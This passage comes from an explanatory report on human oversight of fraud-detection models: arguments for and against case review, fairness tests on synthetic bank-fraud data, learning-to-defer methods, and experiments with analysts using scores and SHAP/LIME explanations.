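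Someone who monitors the totals can see both problems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, give fairness between groups as an example of something to monitor over many decisions instead of one at a time. The bias argument therefore supports system oversight more strongly than case review.

The other objection is that reviewers have prejudices too. Green notes that officials often override models in harmful and biased ways, and Walter cites American judges who overruled risk scores to the disadvantage of defendants. A defender of oversight can reply that models learn from human decisions, so removing the reviewer does not remove the prejudice. That is true, but it is a reason to correct the records and the model, not evidence that another human decision at the end would help. Corrêa and colleagues accept most of the objections and still think the extra safeguard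 is preferable, at least from a regulator's point of view. That would be reasonable if reviewers could only remove errors, but they can also add them, so whether they are a safeguard depends on how they actually decide.

### Someone must be answerable

The argument from responsibility does not depend on reviewers being accurate:

1. When a decision wrongly harms someone, somebody should answer for it.
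2. A computer system cannot answer for anything, because it cannot compensate a victim and no penalty will deter it.
3. A person who oversees the decision can.
4. Therefore a person should oversee every decision that could do serious harm.

Corrêa and colleagues attribute the argument to several philosophers and lawyers, some of whom first made it about weapons. They illustrate it with a doctor who confirms a diagnosis proposed by software and is then accountable for it.

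The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish objects that the overseer may have had little control over what happened. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the overseer to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system's failure and so protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's cases is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software misidentified the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the manufacturer's automatic braking. The local police chief nevertheless suggested early on that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver may well have been looking at a screen instead of the road. Elish argues that people do badly at jobs in which they watch a machine for hours and then have to take over within seconds, so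 the company that designed the job shares the blame.

She finds a similar pattern in the certification of aircraft autopilots. Under the rules she describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. If it does and the handover still goes wrong, the failure counts as the pilot's. A supplier of fraud scores would have the same protection if its contract defined the score as advice and the analyst's decision as final.

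Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the manufacturer faced the lawsuits. Elish suggests this was because the technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and because investigators had already traced the fault by the time the press reported it. A fraud analyst is more exposed to blame because she sees the score and some of the evidence, and can officially overrule the model. Even if she has 79 seconds per case, people can easily say afterwards that she should have noticed the model's mistake.

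A defender of oversight could reply that reviewers should be given real control. But a simpler way to make someone answerable is for the law to hold the bank responsible for every wrongful block, whether or not an analyst approved it. Corrêa and colleagues say that liability exists to compensate victims and deter wrongdoing, and that so far only human beings can fulfil these purposes. Yet companies regularly fulfil both, since a bank can pay compensation and a fine can change its behaviour. Inside the bank, the person who chose the threshold usually had much more control over the outcome than the analyst who received the case.

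Green adds that oversight can weaken accountability. When officials and suppliers can point to a human reviewer, they find it easier to introduce a flawed or controversial system, and the reviewer's presence gives the public a false sense of security. He proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the plan before the agency could adopt it. This suits a benefit agency, but a private bank has no comparable public process, so a financial supervisor would have to take the public's place.

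### People deserve reasons and a hearing

Suppose a benefit agency stops a woman's payments because her declared income does not match its records. She was in hospital when the form was due. The due process argument holds that the agency may not treat her as a fraudster until it has told her what it suspects and listened to her answer. A model cannot account for an explanation its builders did not anticipate, so a person with the power to change the decision must hear her.

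Green describes this argument together with a related one about individual justice, which holds that officials should judge a person's own circumstances and not only the category she falls into. Corrêa and colleagues defend a similar idea, which they call empathy. They imagine a teacher who learns that a failing student has an undiagnosed condition or cares for younger siblings, and who then extends the deadlines. A fixed standard would have penalised the student for something she could not help.

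Discretion makes decisions less consistent. Two people with the same facts may get different results from different reviewers, and someone who explains herself well in the official language has an advantage over someone who does not. A reviewer who does not understand why the model flagged a case also cannot explain it to the customer, and the firm may want to keep the reason secret from fraudsters.

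Secrecy is a weaker objection than it first seems. To defend herself, a customer needs to know which payment or statement the firm doubts, but not how much weight the model gave to her delivery address. A bank can ask "did you make this payment?" without helping a thief much. Money-laundering reports are an exception, because the bank is often not allowed to mention them.

The argument does not establish that the hearing must come before the decision. If a shop wrongly declines a camera purchase, an appeal the same day is probably enough. If a family depends on the money, a hearing months later is no substitute for one beforehand. Appeals also cost less than reviewing everyone, although they reach fewer people. In the example of 50,000 flagged payments a day, about 47,500 belong to honest customers if one alert in 20 is true. If one in ten of those customers appealed and each appeal took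 ten minutes, staff would need about 790 hours a day. The other nine in ten would get no correction, and they are unlikely to be a random sample of the customers affected.

### Someone must be able to stop the system

Models can fail without any sign in their output, for example when fraudsters change their methods or a supplier changes its data format, so somebody outside the model has to notice the failure and stop it. The EU's AI Act reflects this argument by requiring that overseers of high-risk systems be able to halt them with a "stop" button or something similar. Gaube and colleagues use the term "handover" for the basic version of this oversight, in which a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence.

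One objection is that people may notice problems too late, because the true labels arrive so slowly. They may also be unable to take over when needed. In Elish's account of the 2009 Air France crash, the pilots had relied on automated flight and could not recover when they suddenly had to fly by hand. A fraud team that has not made its own decisions for years may be equally out of practice.

Some failures have neither problem. If corrupted address data raises a shop's automatic refusals from 3 per cent of orders to 10 per cent, an automatic alarm can detect the jump within hours, without any fraud labels, and a manager can decide what to do. Decisions about suspending a model come up rarely, unlike payment checks, so the manager can spend a few minutes thinking about each one.

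A stop button is useful only if stopping is safe. If a bank switches off its fraud check, it must let every payment through or refuse them all, unless it has kept an older model or a set of simple rules as a fallback. The person responsible for the button must also be willing to press it, even though stopping causes immediate losses and the losses from carrying on may not appear until later.

### What real oversight requires

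The objections mostly concern reviewers who lack time, information or power. The EDPS therefore asks what would have to be true for oversight to work. It takes four conditions from a team led by Sarah Sterz:

- The system gives the overseer a way to intervene and override its decisions.
- She has the information she needs to understand and evaluate them.
- She has agency, meaning that she is really free to override the system when appropriate.
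- Her intentions fit the role, so that she tries to make the outcomes fair and to protect the people affected.

A firm can satisfy the first condition with one button on a screen, but the condition about agency is much harder to meet. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear rules on when to change it, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

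The condition about intentions can fail even if the reviewer is conscientious. If a lender rewards staff for profit, the model and the reviewer may agree on a loan price that is unfair to the customer. For the same reason, a fraud analyst will learn to refuse customers if the employer counts missed frauds but not wrongful refusals.

The EDPS proposes several measures to support the conditions. Firms should train reviewers on cases where the system was wrong, protect them from punishment for overriding it, and give them enough time. A reviewer can record her own judgement before she sees the model's. For important decisions, a second person can check the case, ideally without knowing what the first decided. Another technique comes from airport security, where software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells the screener whether she spotted them. A bank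 could do the same with confirmed frauds and honest payments, which would keep analysts alert and measure their accuracy.

Agreement rates are harder to interpret. Auditors of a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence found that police followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS says this raises the question of whether the officers were exercising judgement. It may, but if the system were right 95 per cent of the time, officers who always judged correctly would also agree with it that often.

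When there are too many decisions to review them all, the EDPS accepts that people may check a sample, with more checks where the risk is high or the model is uncertain. It also warns that reviewers see the sampled decisions only after they have taken effect, and that people outside the sample may suffer errors that nobody finds. Sampling therefore helps in judging the model but does little for a customer whose payment has been refused.

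### Testing oversight before relying on it

Many of these disputes are about whether reviewers help, which a firm can measure. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of checking. An auditor can use a checklist covering, for example, whether there is a stop button and whether staff have been trained. This is cheap, but a firm can pass while its reviewers miss most errors. Alternatively, researchers can run an experiment in which staff oversee the system for a set period, and record which errors the staff detect and correct.

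Walter would make such tests compulsory for every high-risk use. The simplest compare the outcomes under human oversight with those the system would have produced alone. In an invented example, 150 of 1,000 payments of equal value in a review band are fraudulent. A missed fraud costs three times the payment's value and a wrongly refused customer costs 0.8 times that value, as at the online merchant described earlier.

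| | Frauds missed | Honest customers refused | Cost, in payments' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 150 | 0 | 450 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 850 | 680 |
| Reviewer 1 | 60 | 85 | 248 |
| Reviewer 2 | 90 | 210 | 438 |

Reviewer 1 saves the equivalent of 202 payments compared with approving everything. Reviewer 2 stops 60 frauds but refuses so many honest customers that she saves the equivalent of only 12 payments, or €468 at €39 each, for 22 hours of work. With these costs and this fraud rate, a reviewer adds value only if the share of frauds she stops is more than about 1.5 times the share of honest customers she refuses. A stricter test would compare her with the best threshold the model could apply inside the band, which may do better than approving everything. The firm should also repeat the comparison for each group of customers, since a reviewer can reduce the total cost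 while widening the gap between groups.

The test needs a control group of the kind described earlier, to supply labels for refused payments. Langer and colleagues list other drawbacks. The test requires people trained in running experiments, its results in one setting may not apply in another, and it is unclear how often a firm should repeat it after updating the model or hiring new staff. Small firms may not be able to afford it. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for example by running an experiment when the checklist leaves doubt. Walter also recommends telling reviewers how their past decisions turned out, because this feedback improved decisions in an experiment he ran with colleagues, while explanations of the algorithm did not.

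Walter presents his proposal as an answer to Green. Both would allow human oversight that has evidence behind it, though Walter reads Green as wanting to abandon oversight altogether. They differ more on what should happen when reviewers fail the test. Walter says that nobody should then rely on human oversight and that the law should limit or prohibit it, which on its own would leave the model to decide unsupervised. Green would also require the agency to justify the algorithm, so failure could mean that the agency may not use the algorithm. The EDPS similarly wants systems that violate fundamental rights banned instead of supervised. Green's answer seems better where the model was acceptable only because people were supposed to catch its mistakes.

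Tests like these cannot settle every argument for oversight, because a bank might still owe a hearing to the customers it refuses even if it finds that its reviewers do not improve accuracy.

| Argument | Does it depend on facts? | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| People notice what the model cannot | Yes | Reviewers correct more errors, weighted by cost, than they add |
| People correct bias | Yes | Gaps in error rates between groups are smaller after review than before |
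| Someone must be answerable | Partly | The duty to answer for harm is a moral claim, but blaming the reviewer is fair only if she had real control |
| People deserve reasons and a hearing | Mostly not | The duty holds even if hearings change few results, but the person who listens must be able to change them |
| Someone must be able to stop the system | Yes | Staff notice failures in time, and the firm has a safe fallback |

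## Tests of bias on fraud data sets

Whether human review narrows the gaps between groups depends partly on how large those gaps are in the model's own results. To measure them, researchers need records that show which cases were fraudulent and which group each person belongs to, but banks rarely publish such records. Most tests therefore use artificial data, or real data with artificial groups added.

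### Bank-account applications

Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software, published the Bank Account Fraud data sets for tests of bias. In *Turning the Tables*, Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022) started from eight months of online applications to a large consumer bank. They kept 30 inputs, added random noise to protect the applicants' privacy and grouped age and income into bands. They then trained a generative adversarial network, a pair of models in which one generates rows of data and the other is trained to distinguish them from real rows. From its output they kept a million artificial applications whose monthly volumes and fraud rates roughly matched those of the real applications.

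The base data set keeps the bias in the bank's records, where applicants over 50 were a minority with about twice the fraud rate of younger ones. Five variants change that bias in controlled ways. Where the table has two fraud rates, the first is for the six months of training data and the second is for the two months of test data.

| Data set | Share of applicants over 50 | Fraud rate, 50 and under | Fraud rate, over 50 | Other change |
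|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data (approximate) | 20% | 1% | 2% | |
| Base | 23% | 0.9% | 1.8% | |
| Variant I | 10% | 1.1% | 1.1% | |
| Variant II | 50% | 0.4% | 1.9% | |
| Variant III | 50% | 1.1% | 1.1% | Two extra inputs make fraud easier to spot among younger applicants |
| Variant IV | 50% | 0.3%, then 1.5% | 1.7%, then 1.5% | |
| Variant V | 50% | 1.1% | 1.1% | As Variant III, but the extra inputs lose this advantage in the test months |

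On each data set, Jesus and colleagues trained 100 versions of LightGBM, an algorithm that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. They set each version's threshold so that it refused 5 per cent of honest applicants. They measured fairness by dividing the lower of the two age groups' false positive rates by the higher, so that 1 means equal rates. On the base data, the models that caught the most fraud had a ratio of about 0.3, so they refused honest applicants over 50 more than three times as often as younger ones. Given the sizes of the two groups, that is about 10.9 per cent of honest older applicants and 3.3 per cent of honest younger ones.

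Different fraud rates explain part of this gap. If the model had the same precision and recall in both groups, the older group's false positive rate would be about twice the younger group's, by Chouldechova's identity. The remaining factor of about 1.65 must come from lower precision or higher recall among older applicants.

Many models were fairer on Variant I, where the fraud rates are equal. On Variant II, where older applicants have nearly five times the fraud rate of younger ones, the models were only about as unfair as on the base data, which surprised Jesus and colleagues. By the identity, the false positive rates would have differed by a factor of 4.8 if precision and recall had been the same for both groups. The most likely explanation is that precision was higher for older applicants, since alerts in a group with more fraud are more often true.

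Changes in the data over time did more harm. Models caught less fraud on Variant IV than on Variant II. The drop from Variant III to Variant V was much larger and came with no gain in fairness. The best models on the base data were not always the best on Variants IV and V, so a bank that chooses a model based on last year's results may choose the wrong one.

### How the kind of bias interacts with the model

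In *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) studied which biases in the data make which models unfair. They used more than 500,000 real applications to a large European bank, about 1 per cent of them fraudulent, and assigned each applicant to an invented group, A or B, so that they could introduce one kind of bias at a time. They repeated each assignment ten times and trained six kinds of model in 50 configurations each, with and without the group as an input. They judged fairness by the "80 per cent rule" of US employment regulators, under which one group's error rate should be at least 80 per cent of the other's.

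| Built-in bias | Honest people in A | Fraud in A | Simple remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The groups differ only in size | Same treatment on average | Same treatment on average | Not needed |
| A has a higher fraud rate | Refused more often | Missed less often | Removing the group, or equalising fraud rates in the training data, balances the errors |
| Fraud is harder to spot in A | Refused more often | Missed more often | Equalising fraud rates does nothing, and removing the group widens the gap in false positives |

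Even when the models were fair on average, results varied widely if one group was tiny. If the 500,000 applications were spread evenly over the eight months, a group of 1 per cent would have about 1,250 applicants in the two test months. About 12 of them would be fraudsters, so any estimate of recall would rest on those few cases. If the group's true false positive rate were 5 per cent, chance alone could put the measured rate between about 3.8 and 6.2 per cent, a range about as wide as the 80 per cent rule allows.

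Removing the group from the inputs worked in the second row of the table because the invented group had no proxies. A computer had assigned people to A or B by fraud label alone, so the other inputs could reveal the group only through fraud itself. Real characteristics such as sex usually have proxies. In the third row, removing the group probably does harm for the same reason that removing age did in the earlier example of fake-looking e-mail addresses.

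No type of model was the fairest in every case. Random forests were the fairest when group membership was directly linked to fraud, but the most unfair and erratic when fraud was harder to spot in one group.

Wrong labels could hurt or help a group. Pombal and colleagues relabelled some honest applicants in A as fraudsters until A's recorded fraud rate was double B's, although the true rates were equal. The gap in false positives was larger than when A really had twice as much fraud, because the false labels also made the models less precise for A. When A did have twice as much fraud but the training labels hid the excess, the models tended to have equal rates of false positives and missed fraud for the two groups. A bank that counts refused applicants as confirmed fraudsters risks widening the gap in false positives for any group it already refuses too often.

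### Gaps that appear only after normalising

Kamalaruban and colleagues, several of whom work for the fraud-detection company Featurespace, studied gender bias in card fraud detection. They trained LightGBM models on two public data sets of simulated payments, Sparkov and IBMCard, and set the threshold to allow five false alarms for every fraud caught.

Their normalised gaps are the raw gaps between men and women divided by the larger of the two rates. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and the model catches 80 per cent of the fraud, five false alarms per fraud caught give a false positive rate of about 0.4 per cent (5 × 0.8 × 0.001 / 0.999). If the rate is 0.36 per cent for men and 0.44 per cent for women, the raw gap is 0.0008, far below the audit's limit of 0.05. Even if the model never flagged an honest man, the raw gap would be only 0.0044. The normalised gap is 0.08/0.44, or 0.18,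 which is well over the limit.

A normalised gap is 1 minus the fairness ratio used on the Bank Account Fraud data, so a ratio of 0.3 is a normalised gap of 0.7. The audit's limit of 0.05 is stricter than the 80 per cent rule, which allows a gap of up to 0.2 and would pass the model in the example.

Kamalaruban and colleagues found that, with one threshold for everyone, the gender gaps in false positive rate and precision were within the limit on both data sets before normalisation but exceeded it afterwards. The gaps in recall stayed within the limit either way. On IBMCard, the normalised difference between the fraud rates of men and women was 0.101, which could by itself push the false positive gap over the limit. On Sparkov, it was only 0.024, so the model's precision or recall must also have differed between men and women.

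The audit also tested separate thresholds for men and women, chosen so that both groups had the same number of false alarms for each fraud caught. This can leave one group less protected from fraud. In an invented example, a model with a shared threshold catches 80 per cent of fraud against each group, with four false alarms per fraud caught for men and six for women. To bring both to five, the firm lowers the threshold for men and raises it for women, and the model might then catch 84 per cent of fraud against men but 76 per cent of fraud against women.

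Kamalaruban and colleagues found significant gaps in recall of this kind on both data sets when they allowed few false alarms. On IBMCard, the gap was already significant at five false alarms per fraud, where they had found none with the shared threshold. The share of stolen money that the models caught differed in the same way. At the strictest settings the gaps sometimes shrank, possibly because the models caught little fraud against anyone. Removing gender from the inputs did not help.

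The findings were consistent across the two data sets, but each average came from ten runs that differed only in the random settings used in training. Sparkov's test payments come from 924 simulated cardholders, so a few unusual cardholders could account for a small gap.

### What the remedies cost in fraud caught

Pombal and colleagues divide remedies for unfair models into changes to the training data, the training process and the model's output. Any loss of performance from a remedy matters to a bank because, as Jesus and colleagues note, a drop of a few percentage points in a fraud model's performance often means millions in losses.

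Reweighting changes how much each case counts in training. A common version weights each case by how often its combination of group and label would occur if the two were unrelated, divided by how often it does occur. In the base Bank Account Fraud data, about 1.1 per cent of all applications are fraudulent, compared with 1.8 per cent of those in older applicants' names. A fraud in an older applicant's name therefore counts as 0.62 of a case and one in a younger applicant's name as 1.23, which gives the two groups the same weighted fraud rate. Pombal and colleagues' results suggest that this works when the groups differ only in their fraud rates. It should not be expected to help when fraud is harder to spot in one group.

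With a fairness constraint, the training algorithm looks for the most accurate model among those whose false positive rates differ between groups by no more than a set amount. A tighter limit leaves fewer models to choose from, so performance on the training data cannot improve and may fall. Jesus et al. and Pombal et al. deliberately trained only models without such constraints, so their results do not show how a constraint would affect the amount of fraud caught.

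Group-specific thresholds leave the model unchanged but vary the score at which each group's applications are refused. An invented example with the base data set's group sizes, fraud rates and fairness ratio can be used to estimate the resulting loss of performance. It assumes that the scores of honest and fraudulent applications form overlapping bell curves, equally far apart in both groups, and starts from an overall recall of about 57 per cent.

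| Per 100,000 applications | One threshold | Both groups at 5% | Older group lowered to 3.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest younger applicants refused | 2,490 (3.3%) | 3,820 (5%) | 2,490 (3.3%) |
| Honest older applicants refused | 2,460 (10.9%) | 1,130 (5%) | 740 (3.3%) |
| Frauds caught, younger group | 334 of 693 | 389 of 693 | 334 of 693 |
| Frauds caught, older group | 296 of 414 | 233 of 414 | 200 of 414 |
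| All frauds caught | 630 (57%) | 622 (56%) | 534 (48%) |

If the bank sets both false positive rates at 5 per cent, it catches only eight fewer frauds overall, but it refuses about 1,330 more honest younger people, and 63 more frauds in the older group succeed. If it lowers only the older group's rate, to avoid making anyone worse off, it catches 96 fewer frauds, a drop of 15 per cent. The bank bears the financial losses from this kind of fraud, so older customers do not pay directly for the weaker checks, although a person whose identity was stolen may still have to clear her name. In card fraud, weaker checks reduce the cardholder's own protection.

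The estimate would be worse if fraud were harder to spot in the group with more false positives, because raising that group's threshold would let through even more of the fraud that the model already tends to miss. Only better inputs for that group would improve both rates.

For reweighting and constraints, the bank needs to know only the groups of the people in its training data, but for separate thresholds it needs to know the group of each new applicant. All three methods also depend on accurate labels, which a bank lacks if it counts refused applicants as fraudsters.

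### Learning to defer

A bank with analysts can also reduce errors by choosing carefully who decides each case. Learning to defer is a method in which an algorithm sends each case either to the model or to a particular analyst, whichever has the lowest expected cost. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *m* the cost of a missed fraud and *w* the cost of a wrongful refusal. If an analyst misses a share *u* of frauds like this one and refuses a share *v* of honest payments like it, the expected costs are:

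- approve automatically: *pm*
- refuse automatically: (1 − *p*)*w*
- send to the analyst: *pum* + (1 − *p*)*vw*

Suppose *m* is 3 and *w* is 0.8, as at the online merchant, and two analysts, Ana and Ben, have time for one case each. Ana misses 20 per cent of frauds and refuses 10 per cent of honest payments. Ben misses 40 per cent and refuses 20 per cent on payments like case 1, and misses 60 per cent and refuses 30 per cent on payments like case 2.

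| | Approve | Refuse | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 (30% chance of fraud) | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Case 2 (15% chance of fraud) | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.47 |

An algorithm that took the cases in order would give case 1 to Ana and approve case 2, at a total cost of 0.69. Giving case 1 to Ben and case 2 to Ana lowers the total to 0.63. To find the best assignment, the algorithm therefore has to consider all of the day's cases together.

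Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) object in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* that the method often needs a human verdict on every case, or true labels that do not depend on the humans' decisions. Fraud teams usually have neither, because only one analyst sees each alert and a refused payment seldom gets a true label.

In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) present DeCCaF, a system that needs only one verdict per case to learn from, instead of several. It trains a single model to predict whether a given analyst will be right about a given case. A solver then finds the lowest-cost assignment that stays within everyone's workload limits.

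They tested it on the Bank Account Fraud data with nine simulated analysts, because there was no large public record of fraud decisions by several analysts. One model raised the alerts, and the nine analysts and a second model each decided about a tenth of them. In the main setting, a missed fraud counted the same as 17 or 18 wrongful refusals. The table gives the weighted errors per 100 alerts, expressed as missed frauds, when the alert model flagged 5 or 15 per cent of honest applicants.

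| How the alerts are decided | 5% flagged | 15% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse them all | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Model decides alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Shared out at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Earlier method, with a separate model for each analyst | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| DeCCaF | 3.4 | 3.19 |

Across all six scenarios, DeCCaF cut the cost by an average of 8.4 per cent. When the alert model flagged 5 per cent of honest applicants and a wrongful refusal cost a fifth as much, however, it beat random sharing in only 56 per cent of runs, and its predictions of which analyst would be right ranked cases worse than chance.

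The experiment could not show whether analysts are worth having, because the researchers designed every simulated analyst to cost less, on average, than refusing all the alerts. They left fairness to later work, but they warn that a system like this may treat staff unfairly by giving the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose measured accuracy would then fall. They suggest giving every analyst some random cases so that managers can compare them.

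### Deferring to unfair analysts

Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) measured fairness in *FiFAR*, for which they simulated 50 analysts of four kinds. Standard analysts were on average as unfair as the model, unfair analysts were more likely to refuse honest older applicants, agreeing analysts relied heavily on the model's score, and sparse analysts considered only a few inputs.

They compared two ways of using the team. In rejection learning, the simpler one, the system automatically refused the 5 per cent of cases with the highest scores, gave the next highest to analysts at random until the analysts had no time left, and accepted the rest. In the other, as in learning to defer, an algorithm predicted each analyst's mistakes and matched cases to people. The costs below are totals for the test period, measured in missed frauds. The ranges cover different workloads, batch sizes and, for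 the mixed team, staff absences.

| Who decides | Cost | Fairness ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 918 | 0.33 |
| Mixed team, cases at random | 746–768 | 0.29–0.30 |
| Mixed team, cases matched to analysts | 765–789 | 0.32–0.37 |
| Agreeing analysts, cases at random | 813–816 | 0.37–0.39 |
| Unfair analysts, cases at random | 712–736 | 0.19–0.23 |
| Unfair analysts, cases matched to analysts | 682–714 | 0.23–0.26 |

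Matching cases to analysts in the mixed team cost more than assigning them at random. Alves and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few frauds for the algorithm to predict analysts' mistakes well. Matching did reduce costs when all the analysts were agreeing, sparse or unfair, probably because their behaviour was simpler to predict.

The arrangement with the lowest cost used only unfair analysts and matched cases to them, so a bank that compared only costs would have chosen it. This arrangement refused honest older applicants more than four times as often as honest younger ones (a younger-to-older ratio of 0.24), compared with three times for the model alone.

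### What synthetic data cannot show

In both studies, the simulated analysts' mistakes depended on the inputs on file and the model's score. The analysts could not phone a customer or learn anything else outside the file, so the tests leave out the situation where human review can help most. Alves and colleagues add that their way of constructing the analysts may exaggerate bias, and that researchers should prefer real verdicts where they can get them. *FiFAR* and DeCCaF both use data that Feedzai published, and Feedzai staff also ran the Bank Account Fraud and Pombal studies. Most of this evidence therefore comes from one company and one kind of fraud.

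A gender gap on Sparkov or IBMCard reflects how the simulation's programmers made men, women and thieves behave. Finding one shows that an audit method can detect a gap, but not that banks treat women worse than men. *Applying supervised machine learning algorithms and ensemble models*, a card-fraud study that trains models on Sparkov data, warns that such models may not capture how real payments behave, so it tests them on other data sets too.

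The Bank Account Fraud data are closer to reality because a model trained on real applications generated them, but they do not cover applicants whom the bank screened out before recording an outcome. That screening was light, consisting of legal checks and basic eligibility rules. Applicants also filled in many of the fields themselves, and some lied. Jesus and colleagues say that researchers should use the data only to compare methods, and that no bank should use a model trained on them to detect real fraud.

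Error rates also don't measure how much harm each mistake does. Kamalaruban and colleagues point out that wrongly blocking a payment for essential goods can do immediate harm, while blocking a luxury purchase usually does not, yet both count as one false positive. They recommend judging a model by each cardholder's experience over time, such as over the last 100 payments, but did not do this in their own audit.

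*PixSim* (2026), which simulates instant-payment fraud and a limited number of analysts, records whether each payment was fraudulent even if the system blocked it. Researchers can therefore compare the estimate a bank would make of its errors with the true figures, which no real bank can do for all the payments it refuses. The comparison covers only the frauds that the simulator's designers thought to include.

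## Experiments with fraud analysts using scores and explanations

The simulated analysts in those tests could only behave as programmed. To learn whether a fraud score improves review, and whether showing the model's reasons also helps, researchers have to observe real analysts at work. Explanations are meant to direct an analyst to the right details and help her notice when the model is wrong, usually through a short list of reasons. Three experiments published between 2021 and 2026 tested this with professional fraud analysts. Feedzai staff helped run all three.

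### How Shapley values divide up a score

The standard explanation of a fraud score divides it among the model's inputs using Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share out what a group of players earn together. Suppose a bank's model uses only two facts about a payment, and gives these scores:

| | Usual payee | Foreign payee |
|---|---|---|
| Known device | 0.02 | 0.06 |
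| New device | 0.10 | 0.30 |

A customer's payment to a foreign payee from a new device gets a fraud score of 0.30. Shapley values explain the score by adding the two facts one at a time to a starting score of 0.02, in both orders, and averaging what each fact adds. If the device comes first, it adds 0.08 and the payee then adds 0.20. If the payee comes first, it adds 0.04 and the device then adds 0.24. The averages are 0.16 for the device and 0.12 for the payee, which add up to the 0.28 difference between 0.02 and 0.30.

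With *d* inputs, the contribution of input *i* is:

φ*ᵢ* = Σ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! × [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *S* is any set of the other inputs, and *v*(*S*) is the model's average score when only the inputs in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs it is always one half. The number of sets doubles with every input added, and the online merchant's model has 111 inputs, so the sum has too many terms to calculate directly. SHAP, the usual software, has a version called TreeSHAP that uses the structure of decision trees to calculate it quickly.

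Shapley values are easy to misread. In the example, a new device and a foreign payee together add 0.16 more to the score than they do separately, and the method gives half of that to each. An analyst who learns that the customer has just bought a phone might subtract the device's Shapley value, also 0.16, and conclude that the payment would otherwise have scored 0.14, when it would have scored 0.06.

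The values also depend on how the software fills in a missing input. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, a paper on explainable AI (XAI), Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compare eight ways to do this. If the software fills in the payee from all of a bank's payments, most of them domestic, a foreign payee looks unusual and gets a large share of the score. If it uses only the payments of frequent travellers, the foreign payee gets very little, even though the model and the payment are the same.

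LIME, the other common method, creates thousands of slightly altered copies of the payment, gets the model's score for each, and fits a simple model to those scores, with the copies closest to the original counting most. The simple model's weights are the explanation. Because the copies are random, the same payment can get a different explanation on another run, and *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) lists stability as a concern about the method.

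### Three analysts and a balanced sample

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, ran the earliest of the three experiments at the online merchant described in the first section. Three professional analysts reviewed 1,300 real payments from the merchant's review band. The researchers chose the sample so that half of the payments were fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the payment data, then the data with the model's score, and finally an explanation as well. The explanation listed the six most influential inputs, in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it. It came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a method made for tree-based models.

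| What the analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

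With the score, the analysts decided 15 seconds faster but were hardly more accurate than a coin toss. The drop in accuracy had a p-value of 0.08, meaning that a difference this large would occur by chance alone about 8 times in 100. This was statistically significant at the study's threshold of 0.10, but would not be at the more usual 0.05. Explanations seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy, though the analysts still did best with the data alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described the improvement from explanations as statistically significant, but the 2021 paper itself reports that it was not.

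The analysts also agreed with each other less often when they saw the score. On the payments that all three reviewed, any two of them agreed 77 per cent of the time when they saw only the data and 63 per cent when they also saw the score. This sample was very small, so the difference may be due to chance.

The explanation methods often disagreed. When SHAP and LIME explained the same payment, 41 per cent of the inputs they listed were the same, or two or three out of six. LIME and TreeInterpreter shared 23.5 per cent. LIME used 34 of the 111 inputs across the whole experiment and listed one of them for nearly 90 per cent of payments. The analysts liked it least, possibly because its explanations were repetitive. The reasons an analyst sees for a score therefore depend on which method produced them.

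### The same analysts with a realistic share of fraud

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, but changed several things to make it resemble the job. Fraud made up 15 per cent of the payments, as it does in the review band. Each arm had 500 payments, and analysts could escalate a case to a senior colleague. The researchers also added two placebo arms, one in which the explanation listed inputs picked at random and one in which it listed irrelevant details, such as the seconds on the payment's time stamp or whether the amount contained a 4.

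They calculated costs using the weights from the first section (3 for a missed fraud, 0.8 for a wrongly refused customer), then divided the total by the most the merchant could have earned from the honest payments, including future business.

| What the analysts saw | Seconds per payment | Escalated | Recall | False positive rate | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 79.2 | 5.9% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 9.5% |
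| Data and score | 51.3 | 2.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 8.9% |
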